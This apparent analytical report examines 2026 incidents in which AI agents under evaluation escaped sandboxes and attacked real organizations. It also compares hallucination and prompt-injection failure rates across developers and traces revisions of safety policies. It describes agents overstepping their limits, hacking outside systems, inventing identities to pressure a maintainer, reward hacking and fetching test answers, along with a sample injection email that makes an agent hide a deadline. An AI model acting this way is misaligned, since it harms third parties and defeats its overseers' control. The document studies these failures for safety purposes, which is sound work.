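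Evaluators have good reason to switch off filters that block attacks when they need to measure a model's full abilities. That need does not justify leaving the agent unmonitored, because an observer who steps in only when the agent leaves the test hardly affects the measurement.

The test may have had an avoidable fault. Its creators had warned that some ExploitGym tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have had a drawback, since a task that no earlier model has solved may be what shows that a new model is better. But OpenAI could have checked which tasks had a solution, or given agents an accepted way to report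 that they were stuck.

By contrast, the failure to patch the unknown flaws in Artifactory isn't a failure to learn, because nobody can repair a flaw before finding it. Still, the standard advice in computer security is to assume that any single barrier may fail and to put others behind it. In its report, OpenAI likewise calls for overlapping and independent controls, and says that long-established principles, such as giving each program as few privileges as possible, are "as vital as ever".

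### Anthropic's unsealed tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

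Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out. In the most serious case, an agent attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another case, an agent published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers.

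Anthropic writes that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the runs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Both ideas were already familiar to the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and included blocking outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

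So the remedy was known, and Anthropic was using something like it elsewhere. Whether this was failed learning is less clear, because learning requires an earlier failure to learn from. Anthropic seems not to have known of one in its outside tests, so "carelessness" may be the better word. It acted quickly after OpenAI's disclosure, learning from someone else's accident as Madsen's coal mines did. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review, as soon as it found signs of internet access, and told Irregular and the affected organizations four days later.

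Other developers then reported similar incidents. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, OpenAI found that one of its models had also attacked outside systems during a test at Irregular, where it had mistakenly been given internet access. Meta said that its models had hacked real systems in testing too, and in mid-August it was still investigating how. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, left its sandbox in August to fetch the answers to a test. It also reports that the leading companies had planned but not yet implemented several of the controls it recommends.

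### AISI's open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them took actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

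AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

The timing makes the case worse for AISI. On 21 July, OpenAI had announced that its agents had attacked an outside company in search of help with a test. Four days later, AISI's agents had internet access by design, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited software flaws to get it. A few days is not long to change a testing programme, but Anthropic had stopped its own tests within two. AISI also writes that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so if it was using them in July, it already had the remedy.

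AISI also had an easier remedy, which was to tell the agents to keep away from outside systems and real people. It had not done so because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed telling. OpenAI makes the same point in its account of these runs. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt what an agent may and may not do, and to phrase limits as orders. A model can discover that "you do not have internet access" is false, but "you should not access the internet" still applies even if the connection works.

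### The repeat on 20 September

In its August report, OpenAI promised several overlapping layers of network control. It also set a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggered one of its most serious alerts, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September, 25 days after that report, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again. Its task was to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

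The monitoring worked this time, but the automatic stop did not. Staff were confused about whether the run should have ended, and stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI counted the alert among its most serious, its staff missed their own deadline by about two hours.

This is the closest the record comes to a clean test, because the company had written down the lesson and the remedy before the failure recurred. OpenAI probably couldn't have rebuilt its research network in 25 days, but it didn't have to run its most capable models on the network before the work was done. Within about a week of the incident, it had added blocking controls at two independent layers, so at least that part was feasible. It also paused other work with those models.

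OpenAI had learned something since June, however. After the 27 June alert, the company took more than three weeks to connect its agents' activity with an attack on outsiders. In September, its staff recognised the problem and ended the run within hours, and the worst thing the agent had done was question a chatbot.

OpenAI also disclosed in September that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "prioritising as best as we can based on severity", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If so, OpenAI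 was choosing which failures to deal with first, and some of those it left for later may have had known remedies.

### Missing precautions or unsolved alignment

Many security practitioners think the incidents have an ordinary explanation. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that they reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Another executive said that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment staying secure, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its own tests.

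Practitioners also say they had seen similar behaviour before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai recalls a prototype agent in 2019 that got beyond his co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin says his company had to learn to give its agents rules of engagement. Both men sell security products that use such agents, and Antani's recollection doesn't show that AI companies could have learned from the 2019 incident. But the underlying behaviour, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, was already public. About ten years ago, OpenAI published an example in which a boat-racing program circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

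Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think this explanation leaves out the most important part. A better sandbox keeps an agent from reaching other people's computers but doesn't make it less willing to attack them. Transformer points out that models in ordinary use do have internet access, and quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent." The disagreement isn't purely between professions, since the security expert Bruce Schneier also singles out agents' unsanctioned conduct, which he calls "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

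The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence for the alignment view. As Wijk and colleagues tell it, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 on the message board at the time quickly joined in. Ignorance can't explain that. (It explains more in Anthropic's case, where the agents had been told that everything was simulated. Even there, one model went on attacking in all four of its runs after noting that the target was real.)

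AISI's figures also suggest that the model matters, not just internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while five other models took none in 44 runs under the same general conditions. The runs weren't independent, because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left online. The other models may also have been less capable, but internet access alone didn't produce the behaviour.

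Developers can reduce an agent's willingness to break rules. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, tools it already had. Even that reduction is less reassuring at scale, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one agent's discovery could help all the others.

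Some of the willingness seems to come from faults in training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that they did this more often as training went on. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

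This makes part of the alignment problem look like a quality control problem. Anthropic had known of the danger for some time. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its tasks as faulty. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a task as false alarms. Anthropic believes its checks prevented worse incidents, which its experiment supports but doesn't prove. It also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause.

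The September incident is harder to blame on faulty rewards. OpenAI reported that its training already correctly penalised what the agent did. The agent was still in training, so the penalty may not have had its full effect, and one case can't show how often penalties fail. But if an agent does something that its developer has already identified as a problem and is penalising, the developer has no obvious remedy left inside the model.

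### The incidents sorted by cause

Failed learning and unsolved technical problems are compatible explanations, because each incident required both an agent willing to overstep and a way for it to do so. Either perfect isolation or perfectly obedient agents would have prevented the attacks. In 2026 nobody knew how to build perfectly obedient agents, but much of what perfect isolation required was standard practice, so it is hard to excuse the incidents by pointing to unsolved alignment.

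| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | What people missed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Previously unknown software flaws | Warnings from late May onwards | Failed learning, above all in the restart of 7 July |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Misconfiguration | An open connection that nobody had checked | A missing precaution, with no clear earlier failure to learn from |
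| AISI, 25–28 July | Deliberate permission | A risk judgement that had gone out of date | A trade-off that nobody had revised, and unsolved alignment |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A gap in network controls | A stop that failed, despite the rule set in August | Partial learning, and unsolved alignment |

Agent behaviour contributed in every row, so it can't explain why one organization had a worse incident than another. Misconfiguration is the simplest cause to remove. Anthropic's new rules require testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Unknown flaws are the hardest to remove. Agents are becoming good at finding them, so an isolation method that was adequate for agents in 2025 may not contain agents in 2027. This weakens the practitioners' case as it applies to future agents.

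None of this looks much like indifference in the strict sense. OpenAI's staff investigated each alert they describe and took Artifactory offline within a day of its crash. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported. But the published accounts would probably look much the same if someone had decided that stopping the tests was too expensive, since a company has little reason to disclose such a decision.

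### How much outsiders have checked

Nearly everything known about the warnings at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises and took no payment. They saw more than a thousand full transcripts, but their investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

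METR has since called for deeper investigations, led or reviewed by independent researchers who could run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned to have METR review their cases.

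Researchers who study the models can explain the agents' conduct, but they can't establish what managers knew, which prosecutors may be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show who heard about the message board in May, and whether anyone weighed the risk of another breakout against the drawbacks of delay before the tests resumed on 7 July.

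## Do failure rates differ over time and between companies?

An intrinsic limit should affect every developer that uses similar methods. If one company fails far less often than the others on the same test, the others' extra failures must come from something a developer can change, such as skill, effort or a choice about how the product behaves.

Suppose one company's model fails a test 2 percent of the time and a comparable model from another company fails it 10 percent of the time. The unavoidable failure rate on that test is then at most 2 percent, and existing methods could eliminate at least 8 percentage points of the second model's failure rate. The second company may not have those methods, since developers keep much of their training secret, so its avoidable failures aren't necessarily blameworthy.

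### When the comparison misleads

A lot depends on the word "comparable". Say the two models answered the same 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Second model | 850 | 50 | 100 |

The second model made 80 more errors, but it also gave 350 more correct answers. Its developer could make it abstain more often, but would lose some of those correct answers. The first model's 2 percent error rate is evidence about the intrinsic limit only if people can accept a model that answers about half of their questions.

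Differences in capability cause a similar problem, because a more capable model guesses less often. A lower failure rate may also cost more to achieve, for instance if the developer runs a larger model or has it check every answer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gains in safety can reduce accuracy. A fair comparison should therefore include accuracy, abstention rate and price alongside the failure rate.

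### Hallucination on the same questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that measures most of this. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept the difficult ones. Models get no search engine or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A Google model, chosen because it agreed best with human graders, marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

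The test has two main measures:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model didn't get right

The second is easy to misread. A hallucination rate of 81 percent doesn't mean that 81 percent of the answers are false. It means that when the model didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81 percent of the time instead of abstaining or being partly right. To find the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, one multiplies the rate by the number it didn't get right. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent, so that gives

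0.81 × (100 − 39) ≈ 49

The results from November 2025 include:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |

(The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus follows from its net score of 4.8, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.)

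GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are especially useful to compare because they got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave 10 more wrong answers per 100. At least those 10 were avoidable on this test. Claude 4.5 Haiku is less useful for comparison because it made the fewest errors of the four but also got less than half as many questions right as any of the others.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, so the rate alone can be almost meaningless. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably contained little knowledge and declined to answer nearly every question.

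In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version with 3,000 questions that left out those that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which imply that it answered about 59 questions in 100 correctly and 5 wrongly.

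Carbon therefore gave about 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and 9 fewer correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point, Fable 5.1 scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Some users may weigh wrong answers that lightly, so part of this gap could be a reasonable trade-off, unlike the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

General capability doesn't seem to explain it. Google DeepMind lists Carbon at 59 and Fable 5.1 at 49 on Artificial Analysis' overall index. The hallucination rate makes up 5 percent of that index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the comparison partly counts the same thing twice. But Carbon's lower rate accounts for only about 3 points of the 10-point gap.

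### Successive models from the same developer

Google's models show how quickly a company can change its hallucination rate:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (new version of the test) | at most about 48% | 4% | 2 to 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (new version of the test) | about 59% | 11% | 5 |

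The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate. When it didn't have the right answer, it was no more likely to say so. The rate fell by 38 percentage points with the next model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while Artificial Analysis recorded a drop in accuracy of just one point. Google had eliminated about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, which makes it very hard to argue that those errors were intrinsic to the technology.

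The last two rows use different questions, so they don't continue the series exactly. Argon's accuracy is an upper limit, inferred because Argon was not among the three highest net scores. Carbon, a later model, had a higher hallucination rate than Argon but answered far more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2026) and the earlier paper report that OpenAI's rate rose from 81 percent for GPT-5 to 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Sol almost always gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, but it may still have given fewer wrong answers overall than GPT-5 by getting more questions right. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, answered 57 percent of questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' April results. If Sol was about as accurate, it gave around 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with GPT-5's 49.

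Astra then cut the rate by 41 points while its accuracy rose by 4, so the drop didn't come from declining questions it could have answered correctly. Astra costs about 60 percent more per task than Sol across Artificial Analysis' wider set of tests, which may explain some of the improvement, although earlier gains in knowledge at OpenAI and Google had not reduced guessing.

xAI's rate also fell, from 64 percent for Grok 4 to 17 percent for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. All these falls came within a year of the first results from a prominent test that penalized guessing. The timing supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring encourages hallucination, but the companies may have been working on the problem anyway.

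These rates are for difficult questions and models without search, so they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. On a test of whether models stay faithful to a given text, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7 percent in October 2025, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*.

### Prompt injection across companies

In 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack AI agents, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action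 and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attackers succeeded against every model tested. They succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the earlier reasoning, about 8 of Gemini's 8.5 percentage points were avoidable. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so capability explains little of the difference.

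The comparison has some flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the older model and ran with its reasoning mode on, while Opus 4.5 ran with it off. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, although the organizers hid the models' names and 130 to 160 people attacked most models. These flaws probably can't explain a seventeenfold difference. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, so the competition wasn't fully independent of the industry, but no single developer controlled it.

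The attackers saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, information real criminals seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who adapt their messages as the agent replies.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now publish results from Gray Swan's tests in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

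| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

OpenAI's failure rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol, whose rate was 20 percent. Opus 5's rate on the same test was a tenth of that, so up to 18 of Sol's 20 percentage points look avoidable. Terra and Luna, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, did much worse than Sol, which suggests that customers who choose a cheaper model may be giving up some security.

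These attack rates don't measure how well each model follows legitimate instructions in what it reads, such as the items on a to-do list. Anthropic or Gray Swan would have to test that too before anyone could say all 18 points are avoidable.

### After many attempts

Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. On an earlier Gray Swan test, the rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been about 99 percent. The measured rate is lower, probably because the model reliably resists some attacks and is weak against others. This is slightly encouraging, since developers may be able to find and fix the weak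 spots.

The results also vary widely with the agent's task. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts against a coding agent. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

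Opus 4.6 did far better in a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, in which people emailed an assistant to try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to anything in an email, and the attackers may have been less skilled than Gray Swan's. A failure rate depends on the whole system and the people attacking it, so no single rate describes Opus 4.6.

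Failure rates across Anthropic's own models show large reversals. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in computer use and was the first to get a perfect score on that test. It also reports that in coding, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, while 7.03 percent succeeded on a single attempt against Opus 4.8, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. The models may have got worse, or Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts to its target, may have got better. Distinguishing the two would require running the same attacker against the old model as well.

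For browser agents, by contrast, the reported attack success rate fell. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8 was 31 percent before safeguards, and two months later Anthropic reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Opus 5 result may include the effect of safeguards outside the model. The true rate could also be above zero. If attackers could succeed in 2 percent of such scenarios, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no successes in 129.

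### Tests that developers run themselves

OpenAI reports much faster progress on its own test than Gray Swan's figures show. It built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used the attacks GPT-Red found to strengthen GPT-5.6. One of these attacks, which plants fake reasoning for the model to continue, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Both results could be right, because GPT-5.1 is an older starting point than GPT-5.5, and a developer can block one kind of attack without making the model much harder to hijack by other means.

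A developer's own test is weak evidence because a good result is likely whether or not the product has become safer in general. The company picks the attacks, can train the model against them and decides which results to publish. Companies also report different measures, so a customer can't compare one company's attack success rate per attempt with another's rate within 15 attempts. Outside researchers have disputed vendors' figures. In a passage on alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

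Self-reported figures are more convincing when they embarrass the company or when outsiders carried out the attacks. Anthropic had nothing to gain from inventing a 78.6 percent attack success rate against its own agent. Its browser test used professional attackers and web pages that it had kept out of training. The table of results within 15 attempts is only partly independent, because Gray Swan designed the test but Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own model came first. Gray Swan also gives each company the attacks made on its models during the competition, so a good score on a later test may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

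Artificial Analysis avoids most of these problems by testing every company's models under the same conditions. Companies could still train on its published questions, but that doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

### Whether anyone has reached a floor

Hallucination rates come closest to the steady decline that would suggest companies are learning, despite the reversals at OpenAI and Google. They fell too far, with too little loss of accuracy, for the earlier rates to have been unavoidable. These declines are consistent with the statistical lower bound for base models, because a model can make fewer errors by abstaining. They don't show why companies had released models that so often guessed instead of abstaining. The companies may have made a poor trade-off or failed to learn, or perhaps nobody had yet worked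 out how to reduce the guessing.

Anthropic's models had a far lower failure rate than OpenAI's 20 percent on Gray Swan's test, so OpenAI's result doesn't suggest that failure rates have levelled off at an intrinsic limit.

The record on prompt injection is closer to success on old tests and failure on new ones. Agents that resist every attack in one setting fail in another, and sometimes every agent fails a new kind of test. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese companies failed all 15 cases in a test involving group chats, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. This is weak evidence because Wizwand only collects results, 15 cases are very few, and the models ran without the safeguards of a finished product. Still, we would expect identical failures at five companies if their shared methods had a weakness. The pattern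 favours a mixed explanation in which developers learn to stop known attacks but the underlying confusion of instructions and data remains. Schneier similarly concludes that general prevention is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

Nobody has observed a limit to how far either failure rate can be reduced. The best result on a particular test shows only that the lowest achievable rate on that test is at least that low. For prompt injection, even that applies only to the attackers who took part. In the 2025 competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. A model that withstands this year's attackers may therefore fail against next year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

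Finding a floor would require several companies to keep trying to lower their failure rates on the same test without making their models less useful. Evaluators tend to change the test before that can happen, with good reason, because an old test soon stops distinguishing between the best models. Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from its test after less than a year, and Gray Swan plans new scenarios for every competition.

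## Were limits set in advance or loosened afterwards?

Failure rates can show that a developer could have done better, but not how much failure it had decided to accept. Finding that out requires knowing when it set its limits and why it changed them. Suppose a company decides that its test agents may reach the internet in at most 1 run in 10,000, but they do so in 3 in 10,000. The company is keeping to a trade-off it chose beforehand if it stops testing until the rate is back within the limit. It is normalizing the failure if it raises the limit to 5 because nothing bad has happened so far. It is learning if it changes the limit because an investigation found the connections more or less dangerous than it had thought.

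The closest thing most AI developers publish to a limit set in advance is a safety policy. It names dangerous abilities a future model might have and the safeguards the company should put in place before going further with such a model.

### A test based on policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose a study of successive versions of these policies, which they leave to future work. Researchers would code whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser, then compare its date with those of safety incidents and competitive events, such as a rival's release. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and strengthen or qualify the thresholds. If companies are normalizing failures, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

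A coder who looked only at timing would probably have misclassified NASA, because its engineers accepted more O-ring erosion only after new inspections and calculations. Those findings indicated danger, but the engineers loosened the limit anyway. A coder therefore has to judge whether a finding justified the change, which is much harder than comparing dates. The word "qualify" causes a similar problem, because a qualification can also be a loophole.

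### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

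The change log that Anthropic (2026) publishes is detailed enough for a rough version of the test:

| Version | Main change | Direction | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interval between tests extended from three to six months | Looser | Anthropic had missed the old deadline by three days |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | No specific event given |
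| 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser | The standard was about to apply |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Unclear test results, slow governments, rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Wording clarified | Neutral | Readers' comments |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust given powers over outside review | Stricter | No specific event given |
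| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | A wish to match the threat better |

Version 3.4 followed in July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. New definitions are especially hard to classify as stricter or looser, because that depends on which models would cross the new threshold.

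The 2024 change comes closest to what normalization predicts. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the time allowed. It explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible, but a three-day delay calls for a few days' leeway, not another three months. Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility". In its favour, the company itself disclosed the missed deadline and three other ways it had fallen short of the policy.

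In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The change came just before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic had discovered that it couldn't comply, or had studied the requirement closely for the first time and found it unrealistic.

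### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 is the most important revision. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Barkett and colleagues propose looking for an entrenched clause about rivals as one sign of normalization.

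Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and the policy institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

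Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Instead, it chose to publish a roadmap of non-binding goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Critics say Anthropic removed a constraint just as it was about to matter. The change log partly supports them. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought further duties under the old policy. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while models are far below the thresholds, so its value depends on whether the company keeps it when they get close. Anthropic stresses that it changed the policy before reaching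 the higher levels. That is better than changing it afterwards, but a company could avoid ever exceeding a limit by dropping each one as it approaches.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Holden Karnofsky defends the change. He points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones, though he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitments were binding. If the condition for loosening was public from the start, the change looks more like a trade-off chosen in advance. But some rival is nearly always less careful, so a company could have used this exception at almost any time.

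Version 3.0 therefore followed both safety information and competition, so the proposed test gives no clear result for it. "Normalization of deviance" doesn't describe the change very well, because Vaughan's engineers didn't notice their standard slipping, whereas Anthropic announced its change and argued for it. The change seems closer to a deliberate trade-off made under competitive pressure, though it may still have been the wrong choice.

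### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. Under the second version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

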